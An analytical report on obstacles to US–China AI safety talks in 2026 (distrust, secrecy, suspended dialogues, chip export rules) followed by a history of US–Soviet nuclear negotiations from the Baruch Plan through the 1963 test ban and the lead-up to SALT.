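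American policy gives this suspicion some support. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao works, notes that some people in Washington see it as a reply to the American-led group.

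China's position isn't entirely consistent, however. Its diplomats have called for global rules on AI and suggested a pause in development, according to The Economist. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the magazine that such statements are meant "to make the Americans look bad". A less cynical explanation is that at the United Nations, China has more friends than in a two-sided negotiation and the United States can't set the agenda alone. Hiim and Trøan found that Chinese strategists worry about being isolated in wider arms control forums, which makes those forums harder for China to ignore.

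Distrust of limits is a good explanation for why none exist, but it explains less about the Geneva session, where nobody proposed any. It may still have made Chinese officials cautious there, because once a government agrees that a capability is dangerous, its rival can more easily ask it to restrict that capability. The Lima sentence on nuclear decisions avoided this problem because it didn't restrict what either country could build.

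The United States is also reluctant to accept limits on AI. It has more to lose from stopping because it would give up the chance to extend its lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such limits altogether, citing how much AI could add to a country's power. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said "we have to watch it". If Xi had arrived ready to limit Chinese models, he might well have found no American willing to accept the same limits.

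McGuire thinks that a larger American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. By his estimate, China is about eight months behind and still believes it can catch up. If the gap grew to 18 or 24 months, he argues, China would fear American AI enough to want limits on it. The nuclear record counts against this argument. In 2020 the United States had nearly 20 times as many warheads as China, which refused to negotiate and built more. McGuire could reply that China was free to build warheads, whereas it can't yet make enough advanced chips. But then the American lead would have to last until China gave up trying to make them.

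### Secrecy about one's own systems

A country can hardly agree on limits or compare safety tests without revealing something about what it has. China is unusually reluctant to reveal information about its nuclear forces. In 2021 foreign researchers found large fields of new missile silos in satellite images of China. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that the government said nothing at first, while state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later acknowledged modernising the arsenal, for "reliability and safety reasons".

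According to Zhao, many Chinese nuclear experts hadn't expected the build-up either, and some still don't understand its military purpose. As Xi has gathered power, policymaking has become more closed, with the traditional experts pushed aside and the military largely free of outside oversight. This could leave even a willing negotiator unable to answer American questions. Zhao's evidence is about nuclear weapons, and Chinese AI policy involves private companies and many more agencies, so the problem may be less severe for AI.

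American companies and officials have secrets to protect too. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a safer version of it. The government later lifted the restrictions on the safer version but kept the more capable Mythos limited to approved American users.

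Officials in Washington also worry that safety talks could leak technology. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data used to monitor AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for building AI. If American testers explained how they get a model to reveal its full hacking ability, their Chinese counterparts could use the method to find dangerous models, but also to make their own models better at hacking. Some people in China worry, conversely, that Americans want Chinese safety data to steal secrets from it.

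These fears are a good reason not to share test results, but they don't explain why the incident channel still has no published duty office, telephone number or date for the next meeting. Publishing these would reveal nothing about either government's models.

### Talks suspended as a political signal

China suspended the nuclear talks on 17 July 2024, eight months after the first session. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said damaged China's core interests and "mutual trust" (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*).

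For Beijing, suspending talks is a mild way to object. It does less economic harm than tariffs and is much safer than military action, while continuing the talks might suggest that Washington can sell arms to Taiwan without consequences. Kulacki adds that Lin also complained about US tariffs, technology restrictions and increased military activity near China.

Zhao explains that Western experts use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first or to build many more weapons. Chinese leaders use the phrase for the whole relationship, which they consider stable when the United States accepts China's political system and respects its core interests. They therefore want to settle the political relationship before discussing nuclear weapons. Xiao describes a similar difference over trust. Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually,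 whereas Chinese officials usually think the two sides need it before they cooperate.

Trump and Xi used the same phrase in 2026 when they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." If Chinese leaders still mean by it what Zhao describes, they could consider a new chip rule a breach of that understanding even if every AI official kept to the agenda.

Americans draw a different lesson from the suspensions. If China can stop talks whenever it is angry about something else, a regular dialogue gives it leverage. Officials in Washington may face pressure to delay an arms sale or a sanction to protect the next meeting, and would then be making concessions for talks that both countries supposedly need. AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the State Department spokesman Matthew Miller as saying after the 2024 suspension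 that China had chosen "not to pursue efforts that would manage strategic risks". Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) reports Chinese analysts' reply that Washington was shifting the blame after spoiling the atmosphere itself.

The United States has broken off contact too. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu (2024) complains that Washington cancelled many official dialogues after it began to define relations as great-power competition. Liu works for a Beijing think tank with ties to the state security ministry and doesn't mention there that China suspended the nuclear talks. But the complaint has some basis. In February 2023, for example, the American Secretary of State postponed a visit to Beijing because a Chinese balloon was flying over the United States.

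Even in the nuclear talks, suspension may have mattered less than it seems, because the talks were already going badly. In January 2024, six months before China stopped them, a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk (VOA, *China says nuclear arms talks with US halted over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Mai, in *Why U.S. Arms Control Efforts are Failing* (2024), thinks the talks were unlikely to produce much anyway.

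The AI talks fit this explanation even less well. Neither government publicly suspended them after Geneva, and China agreed to the Lima sentence on human control four months after it stopped the nuclear consultations. There is no sign that the threat of suspension ended this dialogue, though it may discourage officials from putting much effort into one.

### Why chips keep coming back

According to Lucero, many Chinese experts saw little reason to separate AI risk from export controls, because the controls were already hurting Chinese companies while the risks still seemed distant. In their view, a safety discussion that left out chips would cover only the subjects that mattered to the United States.

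American officials have several reasons to refuse. They see the controls as protection against Chinese military and cyber power, so relaxing them for the sake of AI safety talks would weaken that protection. They also fear that China would use the talks to stall. If Washington delayed a chip rule for six months to keep a dialogue going, China would gain six more months of computing power in exchange for some meetings, and could still cancel the next one. McGuire writes that Beijing sees AI safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

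Linking talks to other disputes doesn't always prevent progress. American officials used the threat of sanctions to get the hacking agreement, and they removed a forensic institute from a trade restriction list to revive cooperation on fentanyl. But that removal was a small concession. Advanced chips are central to the competition between the two countries, so Washington would probably refuse any concession on them large enough to interest China.

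In 2026 the American side tried to keep AI safety separate from the subject of chips. None of the four aims Bessent gave for the dialogue in November concerned chips. But on 16 November, as Trump began his trip to Asia, the Commerce Department issued its rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre later rents them out in this way. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because the US government thinks these shipments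 carry a higher risk of diversion to China.

The rule doesn't apply to systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Chinese companies can also still rent computing power from data centres in the United States, where officials can presumably watch them more closely.

The Treasury, Bessent's own department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Trump and Xi met that day. Bessent's department had restricted Chinese AI three days before he sat in on the presidents' discussion of AI safety.

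It isn't clear that anyone meant the timing as a message. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meetings with China. But Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China, had resigned the week before, and the Commerce Department faced criticism for letting chips reach Chinese companies. The administration might have acted that week even without a summit.

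China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The newspaper describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials had complained earlier that month that China wasn't shipping rare earth magnets as quickly as promised. If there was such a bargain, the United States was already trading restraint on chips for minerals rather than for AI safety.

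Washington described the measures as closing loopholes, though it makes little difference to a Chinese company that loses its rented computing power whether they close a loophole or impose a new restriction. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics wrote that if Beijing considered them a new restriction, any understanding reached in Shenzhen would be harder to keep.

China did not refuse to discuss AI safety after 16 November, although a strict version of the linkage explanation predicts that it would have. Xi called for cooperation on AI risks in Shenzhen three days later, and China soon extended its pause on some mineral controls. China had reasons to be patient. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing saw divisions in the administration behind the new curbs and wanted to preserve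 its relationship with Trump.

China remained willing to have its president talk about AI safety in general terms, but there was no public sign of the promised working session. The chip rule or poor preparation may have delayed it, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which. The United States can keep chips off the AI agenda, but China's negotiators will still have to explain at home why they are helping a government that has just restricted Chinese AI.

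### Summit results without working sessions

Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026, but their governments held one known working session on AI in that period. Leaders are good at producing short statements, but others have to do the work that makes those statements useful.

The nuclear talks had the same weakness. Zhao recalls that Biden and Xi agreed at a virtual summit in November 2021 to look into discussions on strategic stability, but their officials didn't hold formal talks for another two years. The Lima statement was easier to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander write that each government already wanted people to control its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

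The incident channel needs much more work from officials. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can help when relations are good, but it depends on a few people. Bessent and He also handle tariffs, minerals and investment, and a deadline on any of those could leave them little time for AI.

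Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now communicate more and put the presidents' understandings into practice. He was talking about US–China relations as a whole, but his advice applies well to AI.

Summits can produce results, since the hacking agreement came from one. In 2015 the presidents also created a dialogue on cybercrime. Their agreement named the two American cabinet members who would lead it, required China to appoint someone of ministerial rank, and called for a first meeting by the end of the year and two meetings a year after that. The dialogue first met in Washington that December.

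The September 2026 statements set a deadline but did not name officials responsible for meeting it, so when November ended without a readout, no particular official on either side had to explain why.

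## What did the first US–Soviet nuclear talks achieve, from 1946 to 1963?

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed controls on nuclear weapons for 17 years before signing their first major arms control treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. In that time they rejected each other's plans to abolish the bomb and to guard against surprise attack, and spent about five years arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests. Scholars disagree about whether the talks or the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made the treaty possible.

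### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity. Once controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Punishment for violations would be "immediate and certain", and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

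Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that the Soviet proposal also provided for destroying existing stocks.

Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

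Baruch also made his plan harder to accept. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an earlier American proposal, relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch added the ban on vetoes. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, written during the negotiations, describes him treating any suggested change as an outrage and giving Gromyko three days to agree. The magazine pointed out that a country willing to break the treaty would probably refuse its punishment too.

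A more tactful negotiator would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal archive. The documents show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, managing how the Soviet position looked. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose inspection altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could still veto any punishment. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

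On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter, according to a newspaper report by Kihss (1946), reprinted in *1946*. The plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

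### Open Skies and the conference on surprise attack

By 1955 both countries feared a surprise nuclear attack. At a summit in Geneva that July, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that they exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air, an idea that became known as Open Skies. The same day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated his own proposal for control posts at ports, railway junctions and other places where armies would have to gather.

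Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet party leader, dismissed aerial photography as spying. Secrecy gave the Soviet Union a military advantage, because photographs would have shown the Americans where to aim and how few long-range bombers it had. Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American bases from published sources. In November Molotov said his government might consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of disarmament. As in 1946, the Americans wanted inspection to come before disarmament, and the Soviets wanted the reverse.

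The United States then began taking the photographs without permission. Its U-2 spy planes first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite in August 1960.

On 2 July 1958 Khrushchev, by then also premier, suggested that experts meet to discuss guarantees against surprise attack. Eisenhower accepted, but the two governments turned out to be "hopelessly at odds" over the meeting's purpose, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). This history of the test-ban talks is based partly on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved.

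When the conference opened in Geneva that November, the Western experts wanted a technical study of the missiles, bombers and submarines that could carry out such an attack, and of ways to watch them. The Soviet side wanted to negotiate over Europe. It proposed cutting foreign forces there, keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany, and allowing control posts and limited aerial photography. The Americans saw this as an attempt to weaken NATO, while the Soviets saw the Western programme as a request for military secrets with no disarmament in return. The conference ended in December without an agreed report.

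### What could the experts of 1958 detect?

A separate Conference of Experts had met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 on the narrower question of whether cheating on a nuclear test ban could be detected. The Soviet delegation wanted the West to promise that a successful conference would lead to a ban. The Western delegation refused, and after two days of argument the Soviets agreed to a purely technical agenda.

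A nuclear explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a radio signal, and the wind carries its radioactive debris for thousands of kilometres. The scientists agreed that a network of posts had a good chance of detecting and identifying atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT).

Underground tests were much harder to identify, because the rock traps the debris from a deep explosion. Only seismic waves escape, and earthquakes produce those too. The best way to tell them apart was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. The scientists wanted clear readings from five posts before they would rule out an explosion. They had data from only one suitable underground test, a small American one called Rainier in September 1957.

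The two sides produced several designs for a worldwide network:

| Design | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet design | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton ones and 90% of 20-kiloton ones |
| First Western calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed design | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

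Even with the agreed network, 20 to 100 events a year, each at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, could be either earthquakes or tests, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. Each of the network's posts would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the Central Intelligence Agency, Scoville counts three major Soviet concessions. Moscow accepted the posts, accepted the principle of inspection, and agreed to let foreign observers occasionally join Soviet flights that collected air samples over Soviet territory. Before the conference, many Americans had suspected that the Soviets planned to test in secret while the West stopped, but Scoville writes that every Western representative he asked had since changed his mind. He thought Moscow would rather openly abandon an agreement than risk getting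 caught violating it.

Neither side's scientists would reveal how well their own country's detection system worked. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, once tried to win an argument by saying that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer and giving the time of each. The Americans had planned 32 explosions but carried out only 30, so Fedorov's list evidently had not come from detection instruments. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had listened to American radio traffic.

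The scientists also had to make a political choice. Designing the network to detect tests of five kilotons meant accepting that a country might cheat with smaller tests and not be caught. James Fisk, who led the Western side, tried to find out whether Washington would accept that risk, but got no answer. The delegations agreed on the network anyway, and the day after the conference ended Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a treaty.

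### How new data undercut the experts

The treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The United States had exploded several more devices underground in Nevada that month, and on 5 January 1959 its delegation reported the seismic readings. The first movement of the ground was less reliable for telling explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and there were about twice as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of any given size as they had estimated. The agreed network could therefore identify explosions only down to roughly 20 kilotons, larger than the Hiroshima bomb. It would need more monitoring posts, more inspections or both to identify explosions down to five kilotons, as originally expected.

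Part of the trouble was that Rainier had registered 4.1 on the Richter scale, not 4.25 as scientists had believed. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so even this small difference added many earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, refused to let a technical group study the data. He said the political talks needed the experts' report as a fixed basis, and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. His American counterpart, James Wadsworth, later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered."

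The United States presented the bad news without proposing a solution. According to Jacobson and Stein, Eisenhower felt obliged to tell the truth, and opponents of a ban would have leaked the figures anyway. Officials in Washington also doubted that government agencies could agree on a reasonable proposal. Matters got worse later in 1959, when American scientists told the Soviets that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physicist Hans Bethe had argued in a paper at the 1958 conference that this would not work.

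The diplomats still made some progress. In January 1959 the West stopped insisting that a test ban depend on other disarmament measures, and in March it accepted a treaty of unlimited duration. The Soviet Union agreed to an international control organisation and to four or five foreigners at each post on its territory. But the two sides couldn't agree whether the organisation could act against the wishes of a nuclear power, a question similar to the 1946 veto dispute.

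### The Paris summit

By the spring of 1960 a compromise seemed possible. The treaty would ban all tests except underground ones too weak to identify, and the countries would voluntarily suspend those while scientists looked for better ways to identify them. The countries still disagreed about how long the suspension should last and how many inspections to allow. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British and French leaders were due to meet in Paris in May.

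On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed almost as soon as it began.

ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev was close to seeking better relations, and would have continued even after the U-2 incident if Eisenhower hadn't humiliated him by publicly showing off American spying. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, blamed poor preparation and said the summit could not have achieved any real success.

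Kennedy's criticism fits the test-ban talks fairly well. The United States had prepared a complete draft treaty, but its agencies couldn't agree to present it and Eisenhower didn't make them. The United States presented a draft in April 1961, under Kennedy. A friendlier meeting in Paris might have settled the number of inspections, but officials would still have had to complete and agree on the treaty. The Geneva talks continued after the summit, but without much momentum.

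### The testing moratorium and the Antarctic Treaty

The three nuclear powers stopped testing during the talks. In August 1958, Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides first tested as much as they could. The Soviet Union set off 14 explosions between 30 September and 25 October, and the last American test came shortly before midnight on 30 October, a few hours before the talks began. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, neither superpower tested again for almost three years.

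This moratorium had no agreed text, and nobody verified it. During a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later, on 1 September 1961. Its new series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. As Scoville had expected, Moscow ended its restraint openly, and the West had no proof that it had cheated before then.

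While it lasted, the moratorium greatly reduced new fallout and slowed weapons development on both sides. But American officials believed that the Soviets had prepared their new series of tests while negotiating, and after it ended they were very reluctant to accept another moratorium without inspection. Until June 1963, however, the Soviet Union would not consider a partial ban unless it came with a moratorium on underground tests.

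The Antarctic Treaty was a more durable result. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed it in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions on the continent. Each of the 12 countries may send observers to any station at any time and may inspect from the air.

The Soviet Union accepted freer inspection in Antarctica than it ever did in the test-ban talks. But it gave up very little, because neither superpower kept weapons there and foreign visitors would find no military secrets. The Antarctic Treaty shows that the Soviet Union did not object to inspection on principle, but is weak evidence that the country would have admitted inspectors to its own territory.

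### How the dispute came down to a few inspections

At first the West wanted both sides to agree on technical criteria for which events inspectors could investigate. The Soviet Union feared this would give foreigners a constant excuse to travel around the country. In early 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed number of visits a year, which each side could use on the events it found most suspicious. The Soviets liked the idea of a limit, and the two sides then argued over how many visits to allow.

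| Period | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | None |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The 1961 Western proposal covered only events above a certain seismic strength. American officials thought the Soviet Union had 60 to 100 of these a year that instruments couldn't identify, but later American research put the figure at 10 to 15. The West had thus been asking for 12 to 20 inspections to check about 10 to 15 events.

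By August 1962 the United States wanted to ban underground tests of every size, and it estimated that 50 to 75 Soviet seismic events a year would remain unidentified. If there were 50 such events and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 14% chance of visiting it with seven inspections and a 6% chance with three. If five of the 50 were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would rise to about 55% with seven inspections and 28% with three.

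In practice, the inspectors could have improved their chances by using spies and satellites to choose where to go. But even in the right place, they might have found nothing. Nobody had tried the inspection methods in a field exercise, and American officials admitted that a careful tester could probably avoid leaving proof.

Seven inspections were therefore better than three, but neither number guaranteed much. The leaders stuck to these numbers largely for political reasons. Khrushchev thought he had already made a concession, and apparently believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that two to four inspections would be enough, which the negotiator denied. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even seven was too few, and Senator Joseph Clark's staff could find at most 57 senators who would support the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds a treaty needed.

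### Ten days in Moscow

In May 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd and 33 colleagues proposed getting around the problem by having the United States offer a ban on tests in the atmosphere and oceans, which it could already monitor without entering the Soviet Union. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts and let its citizens hear the speech.

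On 2 July Khrushchev ruled out any on-site inspections but said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For the first time, he did not insist on suspending underground tests too.

Talks between the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened on 15 July. The Western delegations still wanted a complete ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, to discuss how to verify compliance. The Soviets told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. After a few days the West gave up on a complete ban, and all three delegations began work on a draft partial treaty that the United States and Britain had published on 27 August 1962.

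The delegations made two main changes to the draft treaty. They dropped an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviets opposed. They also replaced a complicated withdrawal procedure of up to 120 days with a right to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened a country's supreme interests. The withdrawal clause took two days to negotiate. The Americans wanted it to mention tests by countries outside the treaty, while the Soviets apparently didn't want to point too directly at China. The delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, and foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

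Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors. Each government could look for explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, using its own aircraft and instruments, so the delegations didn't need an international organisation, a network of monitoring posts in the Soviet Union or an annual quota of inspections. The treaty contained no verification arrangements.

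The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out an underground nuclear test on the day Senate hearings opened, and Kennedy promised senators a vigorous programme of underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers tested underground for almost three more decades, and neither France nor China signed.

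### Did the Cuban Missile Crisis make the treaty possible?

McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, writes that US–Russian nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two governments agreed on the hotline and the test ban within about nine months of the crisis. McGuire argues that it gave both sides a sense of responsibility that China's leaders have never had reason to acquire.

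Sokov (2025), a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, draws a different lesson from the same events in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*. He writes that the delegations kept meeting even when they had no prospect of success. After the crisis, their deadlocked talks gave leaders who wanted to cooperate something to work on.

Both authors give the crisis a large role. They differ over what the earlier talks were worth, and the dates help to settle that.

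| What the 1963 treaty depended on | When it was in place |
|---|---|
| Agreement among scientists that they could detect tests in the air | August 1958 |
| A Western draft treaty that left out underground tests | August 1962 |
| The Cuban Missile Crisis | October 1962 |
| A pause in testing in the air after large American and Soviet series | End of December 1962 |
| Broad support in the Senate for a partial ban | May 1963 |
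| Soviet willingness to let underground tests continue | July 1963 |

The talks before October 1962 achieved more than McGuire's "zero", even without counting the Antarctic Treaty, which McGuire could fairly say was not a nuclear negotiation between the two countries. The moratorium stopped tests for almost three years, and most of the final text of the 1963 test ban treaty came from a draft written seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis began. But McGuire is right that the two governments had not yet signed any limit on their own nuclear weapons.

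The best evidence that earlier rounds supplied the treaty's ingredients is the technical knowledge they produced. In 1958, scientists from both sides worked out which tests they could detect from far away and which might require a visit to the site. Diplomats later used that distinction to decide which tests to leave out of the treaty. The rest of the seismic research contributed little to the final text, and the experts' premature figures caused years of argument.

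The draft text probably saved weeks rather than years, because the treaty is short and Khrushchev arrived with a simple version of his own, much like his government's 1958 proposal. Experience also helped. Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, negotiated the withdrawal clause as foreign minister. Harold Brown, one of the two young scientists behind the 650-post calculation in 1958, was head of research at the Pentagon by 1963 and defended the treaty before the Senate. The United States had also created an arms control agency with its own scientists in 1961.

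The knowledge and experience gained from the talks were not enough on their own to produce a treaty, however. Senator Albert Gore suggested a partial test ban in November 1958, and in April 1959 Eisenhower offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev refused. The two governments did not sign a similar treaty until 1963.

The crisis probably helped to change that. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered a few inspections, after a year of refusing any. But the deadlock lasted another six months, and he withdrew the offer before the treaty was signed. By July 1963 the Soviet quarrel with China had also become so bitter that Moscow published its complaints the day before the test-ban talks opened. The quarrel gave Khrushchev another reason to want better relations with the West. Kennedy had wanted a ban since taking office, and he could tell from the Dodd resolution which kind the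 Senate would accept.

Frightening confrontations did not always lead to agreement, either. In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range in Berlin. Two days after they pulled back, the Soviet Union exploded its 50-megaton bomb. The Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous, and it came after the West had proposed a partial test ban treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev might well have wanted an agreement after Cuba even without the earlier Geneva talks, but their negotiators would first have had to work out which tests they could ban without inspectors.

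## How did US–Soviet talks turn into the limits of 1972?

In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would lead both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin disagreed. In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two governments signed a treaty that limited each to small missile defences. They also froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. They set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry, and that number soon rose.

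### The argument at Glassboro

President Lyndon Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Since 1963 the Soviet Union had been building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, with radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. The United States had not yet decided to build one, and Johnson told Kosygin he was holding back to give talks a chance.

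Over lunch on the first day, McNamara urged Kosygin to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official American summary, Kosygin said he would agree if they considered both kinds of weapon together. McNamara answered that this was what he was proposing. Kosygin also complained about a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, calling this a "commercial approach".

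ChinaTalk quotes the historian Hal Brands's more dramatic version, in which Kosygin angrily replies that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral". The American summary doesn't include this line, but it is condensed. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to the summary, he was rejecting a limit on defences alone, and McNamara said he hadn't proposed that.

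Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought the setting was partly to blame. In August he privately told an American diplomat that Johnson should not have had McNamara speak in front of so many people, according to a letter in the National Security Archive (1967). The lunch had also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin indicated that Soviet officials had debated the subject at length, and said diplomats struggled to answer opponents' technical arguments against an agreement.

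On 25 June Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The summit ended without a date for talks. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system of its own, Sentinel, mainly to defend against the small missile force China was expected to have.

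### How a defence can lead to a larger attack

Suppose country A has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and country B could destroy 800 of them in a surprise attack. A believes its remaining 200 warheads would do enough damage to deter B from attacking.

1. B builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. After a surprise attack, only 100 of A's 200 warheads would get through.
2. A doesn't know how well the interceptors work, or how many B will have by the time A's next missiles are ready. It assumes the worst and puts three warheads on every missile. The 200 surviving missiles now carry 600 warheads, and 500 would get through.
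3. B now faces 500 warheads instead of the 200 it faced before it had any defence. To get back to 100, it must build another 400 interceptors.
4. A can respond with still more warheads. If a warhead costs less than an interceptor, A can afford to continue for longer than B.

If half the interceptors fail, the first 100 stop only 50 warheads, and 550 get through.

The defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. B's first 100 interceptors would stop only a tenth of an attack by all 1,000 of A's original warheads, but if B struck first and left A with 200, the interceptors would stop half of those. A might therefore suspect B of planning to strike first, and launch before it lost its missiles.

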